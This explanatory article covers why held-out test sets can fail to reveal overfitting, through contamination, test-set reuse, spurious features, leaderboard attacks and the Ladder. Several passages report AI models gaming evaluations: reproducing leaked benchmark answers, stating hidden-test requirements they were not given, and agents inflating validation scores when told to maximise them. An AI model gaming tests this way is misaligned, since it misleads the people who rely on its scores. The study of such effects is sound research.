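# Why a held-out test set can fail to reveal overfitting

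## What a held-out test set measures

In supervised machine learning, an algorithm uses labelled examples to learn a rule for turning inputs into answers. The examples might be photographs paired with the name of the object in them, or loan applications paired with a record of who repaid. The learned rule is called the model. It is useful only if it also gives right answers for inputs outside those examples, an ability researchers call generalization. The usual check is to keep some labelled examples, called the held-out test set, out of training and count the model's mistakes on them. This check is meant to catch overfitting, which loosely means that the model does well on the data its developers have and worse on the data they care about.

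Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace many of the principles of held-out testing to Bill Highleyman's 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters. They date its rise to the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA, tired of grand promises, began to judge projects by their results on unseen data. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Moritz Hardt calls the split into training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

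### Splitting the data

For example, CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, has 60,000 small colour photographs, with 6,000 in each of ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. The training set contains 50,000 of them and the test set contains the other 10,000.

Most projects also need a further portion of the data, the validation set. Someone fitting a curve to scattered points, for example, uses the training set to find the curve's coefficients but must also decide how flexible the curve may be. The training set is a bad guide to that choice, because a more flexible curve always passes at least as close to the training points. The standard procedure, given in course notes from the University of Edinburgh, is to fit each variant on the training set, compare the variants on the validation set, and use the test set only to report how well the chosen one is likely to do on future data. But Recht,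 Roelofs and colleagues (2019) note in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that most papers on ImageNet, a large image collection, use its validation set for both development and testing.

### From test error to population loss

The simplest way to score a classifier is the 0-1 loss: one for a wrong label, zero for a right one. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that produces pairs of an input $x$ and its label $y$, and $f$ for the model. The population loss is the average 0-1 loss over the whole distribution, which is the same thing as the probability of a mistake on a new example:

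$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\big] = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[f(x)\neq y].$$

Nobody can compute this number for real photographs, because nobody has the distribution. What a developer can compute is the test error, the share of mistakes on a test set $S$ of $n$ examples:

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i].$$

The test error, which is one minus the accuracy, is used to estimate the population loss. This works if the test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$ (i.i.d.) and the model does not depend on them.

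A lookup table is an extreme example of how training error can differ from population loss. Suppose a model only stores the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with their labels. It returns the stored label for any image it has stored, so its training error is zero. For any other image, it picks one of the ten classes at random. It is therefore wrong on nine in ten new images, and its population loss is about 90%.

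Training error cannot distinguish this lookup table from a good classifier, because good classifiers often have zero training error too. The deep networks tested in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) usually labelled every training image correctly. Widely used designs among them labelled about 93% of the 10,000 test images correctly, compared with the roughly 10% expected from the lookup table.

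The training images are poor evidence of the model's error because the algorithm chose the model to fit them. A fresh example played no part in that choice, so the chance that the model mislabels it is exactly $L_{\mathcal{D}}(f)$, however the model works and even if it memorised the training images. Each test example is then like one toss of a coin that lands on "wrong" with that probability, and the test error is the share of tosses that came up wrong.

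### How close the estimate is

With enough tosses, the observed share settles near the true probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives the rate. For a model fixed in advance and any margin $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr\big[\,|L_S(f)-L_{\mathcal{D}}(f)|\geq\varepsilon\,\big]\leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To get 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

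$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ this comes to 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a model mislabels 6% of a test set that size, its population loss lies between roughly 4.6% and 7.4%. The 95% means that at least 95% of randomly drawn test sets of 10,000 examples would give an error within 1.4 points of the population loss. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. With 2,000 test examples the margin is about 3 points.

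Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every possible error rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution, is tighter. For 10,000 examples, Recht and colleagues put it at no more than one percentage point either way, and it narrows further as accuracy rises.

The formula doesn't depend on the model or the size of the training set, so a network with a hundred million parameters gets the same margin as a straight line. This is why the method suits models whose inner workings nobody understands. For the same reason, the guarantee covers only the average loss over $\mathcal{D}$, not how the model arrives at its answers.

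### What the guarantee takes for granted

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for treating test error as an estimate of population loss: the test data are independent of the models, the examples are i.i.d., and there are enough examples, which is the only condition that is easy to check by counting.

A test set can fail to be independent of the model in two ways. First, the training data may contain copies of test examples. The lookup table would label every copied image correctly, so if a tenth of the test set consisted of exact copies, its expected accuracy would rise from 10% to 19% with no gain on new images. Second, the developers may have picked the model because it did well on this test set. The formula above applies to one model fixed beforehand. When the best of many candidates is picked, its score partly reflects luck, so a bound that holds for all the candidates at once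 has to be wider. Hardt remarks that test sets should have been locked in a vault according to statistics, but practitioners put them on the internet for everyone.

The test examples must also be independent of each other. Ten thousand frames from ten videos are closer to ten independent examples than to ten thousand, so a margin of error calculated from ten thousand is far too narrow.

Then there is the question of which distribution the test set comes from. Write $\mathcal{Q}$ for the deployment distribution, the cases the model meets in actual use. The gap between error in use and test error splits into two parts:

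$$L_{\mathcal{Q}}(f)-L_S(f)=\big[L_{\mathcal{D}}(f)-L_S(f)\big]+\big[L_{\mathcal{Q}}(f)-L_{\mathcal{D}}(f)\big].$$

Hoeffding's inequality bounds only the first bracket, and adding more test examples from $\mathcal{D}$ does not change the second. The second bracket is zero if the two distributions are the same. A difference between them is called distribution shift, and it can come from a change in the inputs, for example, or in how often each class occurs. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, suspected that the assumption of no difference is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

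A shift most harms a model that relies on a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label in the collected data but not everywhere the task applies. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a spurious feature as one that, during training, carries information about the label beyond what the core features carry, but carries none during deployment.

A common example is a classifier meant to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a model can do well by using only the ground. Suppose a model does this, and 5% of the collected photographs show the animal on the other animal's usual ground. The population loss is then 5%, and the error on a test set of 10,000 photographs will very likely be between 3.6% and 6.4%. If half the photographs in actual use show the unusual pairing, the model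 is wrong half the time. The test set correctly estimated the population loss, but the developer wanted to know the error rate in actual use.

Even when the distributions match, the labels and the metric must also reflect the intended task. Labels are often conventions. In Hand's consumer credit example, a lender may count a customer as having defaulted after three months of missed payments and later decide that four months is more useful. A model with a low test error on the three-month labels then predicts an outcome the lender no longer uses. Labelling mistakes matter too. If 3% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model has a test error of 3%.

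The 0-1 loss counts all mistakes equally, so a model that declares everyone healthy has an error of 1% in a screening programme where one person in a hundred has the disease. Hand observed that developers often fit a model by one criterion and report its performance by another, while the application depends on a third. Even a score with a narrow confidence interval supports a claim about a task such as "image classification" only under further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka call these assumptions construct validity, a term they take from psychological testing.

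### Three things that go by the name of overfitting

*Overfitting to the sample*, the textbook meaning of overfitting, occurs when a model fits accidents of its particular training examples, so its error is higher on fresh examples from the same distribution. The lookup table is the extreme case. An untouched i.i.d. test set is meant to expose this kind of overfitting and does so reliably.

There is no agreed threshold for how large the gap between training and test performance must be to count as overfitting. The 2018 study by Recht and colleagues uses the gap between training and test accuracy to measure what it calls training set overfitting, and by that measure nearly every modern network overfits. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, reserves the term for large gaps. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) goes further,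 listing as a common misconception the belief that a training loss of zero, or a training accuracy above the validation accuracy, is enough to show overfitting.

*Adaptive overfitting* is overfitting to the test set. When developers choose or tune models by their results on the same test examples, the test error comes to understate the population loss. Developers can detect this with a new test set from the same distribution, but not with the reused one, because its error is already biased.

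*Overfitting to the distribution* means relying on patterns that hold throughout the training distribution but are not part of the intended task. The training error, test error and population loss may all be low and accurate in this case. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify such pictures correctly: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. The error on a test set with the same arrangement cannot show which rule the network learned. The network had learned to use position, and its performance fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and class.

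These labels are not standard. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) uses "distributional overfitting" for the gap between a test set and the true distribution. That meaning is close to adaptive overfitting and unrelated to stars and moons.

### Whether the distribution case deserves the word

Researchers disagree about whether relying on a pattern that holds throughout the training distribution counts as overfitting. Narrow definitions exclude it. Hand defined overfitting as fitting the idiosyncrasies of the data "rather than merely of the distribution from which the data arose", and *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) restricts the term to patterns present "only by chance" in the training set. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish overfitting features, which fail on an i.i.d.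 test set, from shortcut features, which pass it.

Other writers use "overfitting" more broadly. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, warns that complex models have more capacity to "overfit spurious correlations". Its example is the legend of a military tank detector that learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks, because the photographs with and without tanks were taken on different days. An undated forum post, *the true test dataset for a generalised task*, uses "the other type of overfitting" to mean fitting the data distribution rather than the task the developer intended.

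A practical argument for the narrow view is that the two kinds of pattern need different remedies. Enlarging the training set weakens chance patterns but not patterns that belong to the distribution. For example, adding ten times as many photographs of cows on grass would only reinforce the association between cows and grass. Geirhos and colleagues stress that such patterns persist even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

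Overfitting and distribution shift can each be mistaken for the other. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* describes students who test a model on images very different from its training data and attribute its failure to overfitting, when the cause is that the images come from a different distribution. The paper on clinical models finds that some models that seem to fail because they were moved to another hospital had overfitted their original sample.

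One argument for the broad view is that in both cases a model follows its data too closely for the purpose at hand and does worse later. Hand himself wrote that when the definition of a class changes after training, a finely tuned model does worse, much as an overfitted one does, though random variation is not the cause, and that a simpler model may do better.

The narrow usage seems more useful for interpreting a test score, because an i.i.d. test set can reveal a fit to chance but not a fit to the distribution. The broad usage also requires a target distribution, which its users often fail to name. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition of "spurious". The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it fails to generalize,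 but the papers rarely specified which data it should generalize to. No correlation holds under every possible distribution, so without a named target the criticism would apply to any model. For example, a classifier that relies on grass in the background can keep doing so if its camera only ever watches one pasture.

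## Overlap with the training data and repeated use of the test set

A model can stop being independent of the test set if its training data contains copies of test examples, or if developers repeatedly use test scores. Both tend to make the score too high.

### Near-duplicate images

The CIFAR images come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million small pictures gathered automatically through web search engines. The same photograph often appears on the web in several versions, cropped, shifted or recoloured. A random split can then put one version in the training set and another in the test set, and a filter that removes only exact copies will miss the pair.

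Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, counted such pairs in CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100, a related dataset of the same size with 100 classes. They trained a small neural network on the training images and used its internal features, a list of numbers describing each image, to find the training image most similar to each test image. An annotator then went through the pairs, most similar first, and marked each as an exact copy, the same shot with different processing, a different but very similar shot, or different. The annotator stopped after 20 "different" pairs in a row.

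In CIFAR-10, 286 of the 10,000 test images had a duplicate in the training set and 39 had one within the test set, for a total of 3.3%. In CIFAR-100, the counts were 891 and 104, or 10%. Most duplicates were the same photo processed differently. Barz and Denzler suppose that CIFAR-100 has more of them because its classes are narrower, and 500 different maple trees are harder to find than 5,000 different birds. The count also depends on how similar two images must be to count as duplicates. Recht and colleagues had earlier put the CIFAR-10 figure at 8%.

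Networks do much better on test images that have a duplicate in the training set. ResNet-110, a widely used design, mislabelled none of these images in CIFAR-10, against 5.3% of the whole test set. On CIFAR-100 it mislabelled 2.9% of them, against 26.1% overall. Barz and Denzler then replaced every duplicate in the test sets with a new picture from Tiny Images and tested six network designs again. The error rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, while on CIFAR-10 two networks that had been 0.01 points apart changed places.

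Memorisation explains only part of that rise. If the duplicated images had been as hard for ResNet-110 as the others, its CIFAR-10 error would have been about 5.4%. Its error on the new test set was 5.8%, so the replacement images must have been harder for it than the images that were kept. On CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives 28.3% and the measured error was 29.2%, so memorisation accounts for most of the rise there.

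The stable ranking is reassuring only about designs that researchers had published. All six networks were large enough to memorise the whole training set. Barz and Denzler suggest that the duplicates may have kept smaller designs from being published, because a network that generalises equally well but cannot memorise would have scored worse.

### Contamination in language models

Large language models learn from text scraped from the web, where the questions and answers of public benchmarks also appear. Researchers call training data contaminated when it contains test examples or close copies of them. Developers commonly remove documents that share long runs of words with a benchmark, but this filter can miss reworded questions.

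Researchers can look for contamination by writing a new test as similar as possible to the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human annotators wrote the new problems without using language models. The researchers matched the new problems to GSM8k in number of solution steps and size of answers, and discarded those on which a second annotator got a different answer. The 1,205 problems that remained, out of 2,108, became GSM1k.

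The comparison is only useful if the two sets are equally hard. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k's release also scored about the same on both sets.

Some 2024 models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse in almost every version. The leading models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to show larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. However, the correlation was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), and the drops also reflect any tuning against GSM8k scores.

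Contaminated models could still solve new arithmetic problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems than on the original test, but it still solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no gap between the two scores, and Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had removed test problems from the training data for that model alone. They suspected that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

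By 2026 the leading models were affected too. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from real issues in open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

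Faulty tests were part of the trouble. OpenAI had engineers review the 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution fails unless it happens to use that name. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

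A model that has seen the original solution can pass such tests, and OpenAI found signs of this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one, the model mentioned a parameter that the problem description did not require, along with the software release that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with up to 15 rounds of prompts per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some problems. This shows that the models had been exposed to some of the problems or their solutions, but not how much the exposure raised their scores.

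In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues published more direct evidence in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They tested four base models, which are language models trained to continue text but not yet tuned to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, in order and with the correct answers. One reproduced a programming problem, including the original's misspelling "examble".

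The researchers counted a test example as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer without being given any of them in the prompt. By this measure, the leaked share for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, was 96.3% of HumanEval (short programming problems), 85.4% of OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and 80.1% of GSM8k. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9.1%, 0% and 0.8%. A figure of 0% does not prove that the training data were clean, because a model may have seen examples that it does not reproduce. On the WinoGrande benchmark, a match is weak evidence of leakage because the sentences come in pairs that differ by a single word, so a model can write the second from the first.

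Qin and colleagues also recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked example wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

This adjustment is harsh because it assumes that the model could not have answered any leaked question unaided. It lowers ERNIE's GSM8k score from 91.2% to 17.2%. Only 19.9% of the problems had not leaked, so a score of 17.2% means that ERNIE answered about 86% of the unleaked problems correctly. The same calculation for OpenBookQA gives 97%. Even these figures may be too high, since the model may have trained on the remaining questions too. The study proves that test questions were in the training data, but the size of their effect on the scores remains uncertain.

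Hidden tests do not fully solve the problem. Qin and colleagues ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out on a computer. In 9 of 63 tasks, it stated requirements that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions, compared with 1 of 63 for an earlier model, Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts. Some of the requirements might also be guessable, such as the usual ranges of the four voices in a task on four-part harmony. A more secure approach is to retire test questions after one use, as Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*.

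### Why reusing a test set is risky

A test set can lose its value even if no test example ever reaches the training data, because every published score reveals a little about the test labels. Testing many models is not a problem in itself. Suppose a developer fixes $k$ models $f_1,\dots,f_k$ before seeing any scores. The chance that at least one score is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is no larger than the sum of the chances for each model. Adding up Hoeffding's inequality $k$ times gives

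$$\Pr\Big[\max_{1\leq i\leq k}|L_S(f_i)-L_{\mathcal{D}}(f_i)|\geq\varepsilon\Big]\leq 2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the margin within which all $k$ scores lie with 95% confidence:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test examples, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. It grows slowly because $k$, the number of models, appears only inside a logarithm.

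The calculation fails if the developer chooses each model after seeing the earlier scores. The choice of the last model then depends on the test set, so the bound has to cover every model the developer might have ended up with. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) count these possibilities in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. A score on $n$ examples can take $n+1$ values, so up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ sequences of scores can precede the last model, and each could lead to a different choice. Replacing $k$ with this number gives a margin of 68 points for a thousand models and 10,000 examples, which is too wide to be useful.

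### How random guesses can score 65%

A useless bound might only mean that the proof is too cautious. But Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack that produces errors of this kind. Take a test set of 10,000 examples whose labels, yes or no, come from coin flips. No model can predict the label of a fresh example, so every model's true accuracy is 50%. The attack has three steps:

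1. Submit 2,500 lists of random guesses and note the score of each.
2. In every list that scored below 50%, reverse all the answers, so that the list now scores above 50%.
3. Build a final list by taking, for each example, the answer that most of the 2,500 lists give.

A random list typically scores within about half a percentage point of 50%. After step 2, the average score is about 50.4%, because every list now scores at least 50%. For any one example, the expected number of correct votes is therefore about 1,260 out of 2,500, with a standard deviation of 25. A majority requires more than 1,250 votes. The expected count is 0.4 standard deviations above that threshold, so under a normal approximation the majority is correct about 65% of the time. The final list therefore scores about 65% on this test set, but it would still be right only half the time on new examples.

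The 2,500 random lists did not depend on any scores, so the bound for fixed models applies to them, and all their scores are very likely within 2.4 points of their true values. Only the final list used the scores, and its score is 15 points too high. Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring lists, whereas this example reverses them, and they prove that the error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. Keeping the error constant therefore requires the test set to grow as fast as the number of submissions.

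Adding random noise to each published score makes the attack less effective. The test set size needed to answer $k$ adaptively chosen questions then grows only with $\sqrt{k}$. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026), this is the best possible rate if the organiser must answer every question accurately.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard's main purpose is to show the best result so far, so it does not have to report the test error of every submission. Blum and Hardt use this to design a safer leaderboard called the Ladder. The organiser picks a step size $\eta$, for example one percentage point, and computes the test error of each submission. If the error is lower than the best published so far by more than $\eta$, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best.

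This defeats the coin-flip attack because nearly all the random lists get the same reply, so the attacker cannot tell which of them scored above 50%.

The proof counts possible histories again. An error lies between 0 and 1, so the best can improve by a full step only about $1/\eta$ times. To describe everything the developer has seen, it is enough to list the rounds in which the best improved and the new value each time. The length of that description grows with the logarithm of $k$, whereas a full list of scores grows with $k$ itself. With a well-chosen step size, the error of the published best score is at most of the order of

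$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The guarantee is still loose for realistic numbers. For a thousand submissions and 10,000 examples, the full formula allows an error of about 16 points. The guarantee is useful because the error it allows grows slowly as submissions accumulate, as the following comparison shows.

| What the organiser publishes | How the test set must grow with $k$ submissions, for a fixed accuracy |
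|---|---|
| Exact scores of models fixed in advance | $\log k$ |
| Exact scores of models chosen using earlier scores | $k$ |
| Scores with added noise, models chosen using earlier scores | $\sqrt{k}$ |
| Only clear improvements on the best score (the Ladder) | $\log k$ |

Blum and Hardt also built a version that sets the step size automatically, based on how much two models' results differ across the test examples. They tried it on 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The resulting ranking hardly differed from Kaggle's own, so the protection did almost no harm to the ranking in that contest. It also had little to prevent, since the ordinary scores showed no sign of adaptive overfitting.

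A participant can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts if each account has its own record to beat. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### How much reuse inflates scores in practice

Most public benchmarks have no such protection, yet the damage from ordinary reuse appears to be small. Evidence for this comes from the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, covered in the next section, and from Kaggle competitions. Kaggle divides each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see only their public scores during the contest, and the private scores decide the winner. A public score clearly higher than the private one suggests adaptive overfitting.

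Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions. They looked most closely at 34 that were scored by accuracy and had at least 1,000 submissions each. In all but one of the 34, public and private accuracy rose together and stayed close. In the exception, the public and private test data came from different distributions.

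The top tenth of submissions should show the most overfitting, since competitors had tuned them most. In the four largest contests scored on accuracy, the public and private scores of these submissions differed by about one point at most. Two smaller contests had larger gaps. One had only 90 public test examples, and the other drew about 4,000 examples from the brain recordings of seven people.

One of the four large contests, on speech recognition, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test examples. With that many submissions and examples, the coin-flip attack would score about 99% on a two-class test set. But the best submissions in the contest tended to do slightly better on the private part than on the public part.

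Roelofs and colleagues found some sign of adaptive overfitting. They calculated how large the gaps should be by chance alone, and most of the large contests had more big gaps than expected, especially among the top submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a tiny difference can be distinguished from chance. Kaggle also discourages overfitting by limiting how often competitors may submit and awarding prizes on the private score. Neither rule applies to a researcher who tunes a model on a published benchmark.

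Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured what happens without those restrictions. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. The researchers trained 36,000 models on two image or signal datasets and three language tasks, with eight network designs for each. In each run they tried 30 random settings for a design, then chose the best setting once by accuracy on a validation set and once by accuracy on the test set. They reported test accuracy in both cases, so the difference is the inflation caused by tuning on the test set.

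On CIFAR-10, the inflation was between 0.08 and 0.18 points, depending on the design. On RTE, a language task with only 2,767 examples in total, it was between 1.3 and 2.8 points. For 35 of the 40 combinations of design and dataset, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The inflation was not real progress, since the CIFAR-10 settings chosen in the two ways had about the same accuracy on a rebuilt test set.

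When every design was tuned on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three datasets. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent designs swapped places, but the top design did not change. When one design was tuned on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, it overtook a rival in 18 of the 40 cases. Tuning on the test set is therefore most harmful when only some developers do it, or when readers treat the reported accuracy as an estimate of performance on new data.

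These results apply to random search, which chooses each setting without using earlier scores. Fregonara and colleagues note that methods that learn from earlier scores could overfit more. The experiment therefore measures the luck in picking the best of 30 candidates, but not the effect of feedback from earlier scores, which the coin-flip attack relies on.

### Why the inflation is usually small

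Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers often behave as if they were using the Ladder. If they react only when a model clearly beats the previous best, they learn little about the test set, even if they can see exact scores.

The models are also less varied than the theory allows. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If models with the same accuracies had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%. When two models fail on the same images, their scores are too high or too low together, so testing the second gives the developer little extra chance of a lucky result.

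Because of this similarity, researchers can test more models on the same data. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and a margin of one point, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 models fixed in advance. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues also prove a result for adaptively chosen models, but their proof assumes a stronger form of similarity.

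The number of classes also affects how much an attacker can learn from each score, according to work by Feldman and others that Mania and colleagues cite. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one when there are two classes, but rules out only one possibility when there are a thousand, so the attacker learns much less.

A further explanation is that successful models have short descriptions. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores but often keeps only a brief recipe: a type of network, a training method and a few settings. There are far fewer short recipes than possible sequences of scores. If the final model depends on the test set only through the recipe, the bound has to cover only the possible recipes.

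*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested this idea with AI agents, which can start with no memory of earlier work. One agent developed models on eight datasets, using validation scores as feedback. A second agent summarised the resulting strategy in a prompt of very few tokens (the words or word fragments that language models process). A third agent received only this prompt and the training data, and tried to match the first agent's performance.

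Prompts of 32 tokens were enough to reproduce most of the performance. In one language-modelling task, 16 tokens were enough, but results were much worse at 8 tokens because the prompt no longer included settings such as the batch size.

The researchers also checked that the method could fail. They gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Short prompts did not reproduce these false gains.

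In another experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model had beaten the best so far, and it did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. This one-bit feedback also gives a usable guarantee. With 5,000 validation examples and at most 50 models, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement.

The guarantee for short prompts is much weaker. With 5,000 examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it allows an error of about 20 percentage points for a 32-token prompt, because it counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. It also assumes that the third agent has no information about the validation data except what is in the prompt. This is doubtful for a dataset such as CIFAR-10, because a language model's training text may include years of advice on what works on it. The experiments therefore support the claim that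 good recipes are short more strongly than they support the accuracy of any particular score.

### Leaderboards with several criteria

The Ladder's protection depends on one model being the best. Language-model benchmarks often have separate scores for mathematics, programming, translation and other tasks, and users who value these tasks differently will rank the models differently. Allouah and Duchi show that this gives developers many more chances to set a record, and that each record can reveal more about the test set.

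For example, suppose three models are released in turn, with errors on two tasks of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). If both tasks count equally, the second model is the best so far, with an average error of 0.4 against 0.5 for the first. If only the second task counts, the third model is the best. Each new model sets a record under some weighting of the tasks, but a leaderboard with equal weights would show only one improvement. The number of models that can successively set a clear record grows exponentially with the number of tasks.

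Allouah and Duchi prove how large the test set must be if the leaderboard has to give an accurate best score for every possible weighting of the criteria. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required size still grows only with $\log k$. But once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of $\log k$, the required size grows with $\sqrt{k}$, as if the organiser had to answer every question. This remains true even if the leaderboard shows only the approximate winner for each weighting, without scores.

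They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router, a program that sends each question to one of two existing language models. The routers chose at random, so they could not be a real improvement. After up to 32,768 submissions, they combined the most successful routers by majority vote, much as in the coin-flip example.

The attacker received one of two kinds of feedback. In one setting, the leaderboard published a router's overall score only if that score set a new record. In the other, it published a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on one. The researchers then counted how often the final router came first on the reused test data but not on separate data.

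| Benchmark | False winners, overall records only | False winners, scores for each task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

The final router never came first on the separate data. Publishing scores for each task made the attack more successful on all four benchmarks, but it could also succeed when the leaderboard published only overall records. Unlike the Ladder, this leaderboard published every record, however small the improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 8.4% with overall records and 66.8% with scores for each task. Larger margins reduced the rate further but also began to hide real improvements.

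The attack shows what a determined developer could do. Allouah and Duchi do not answer how often ordinary development has the same effect. The reassuring Kaggle results do not answer this either, because those contests ranked competitors by a single score.

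## Rebuilding the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

The most direct way to find out whether reuse has inflated a benchmark's scores is to test the same models on new examples from the same distribution. Nobody had reserved such examples for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so Recht and colleagues collected new ones by repeating the steps used to build the original test sets. This produced CIFAR-10.1 in 2018 and ImageNetV2 in 2019. Every model lost accuracy on the new test sets, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

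### New images for CIFAR-10

The pictures in Tiny Images are grouped by the roughly 75,000 search keywords used to find them. To make CIFAR-10, a later team chose keywords that belonged to its ten classes, such as "chihuahua" for dogs, and paid students to select suitable pictures. The team left some pictures unused under every keyword it chose, so Recht and colleagues could draw on those.

The mix of keywords matters. The most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", and fire trucks are mostly red, unlike dump trucks. A new test set with a different mix could be harder for reasons that have nothing to do with overfitting. Recht and colleagues therefore matched the mix in five steps:

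1. Find the exact copy of each CIFAR-10 image in Tiny Images, note its keyword, and list the 25 most common keywords in each class. These 250 keywords cover more than 95% of the dataset.
2. Have one researcher play the part of the students, looking through the CIFAR-10 images for each keyword and then choosing new ones. This gave about 9,000 candidates.
3. Have a second researcher remove images that are unclear or break the original labelling rules.
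4. Draw a random subset with the same proportions of keywords as CIFAR-10.
5. Remove near-duplicates, both within the new set and between it and CIFAR-10, after checking the ten nearest neighbours of each new image by eye.

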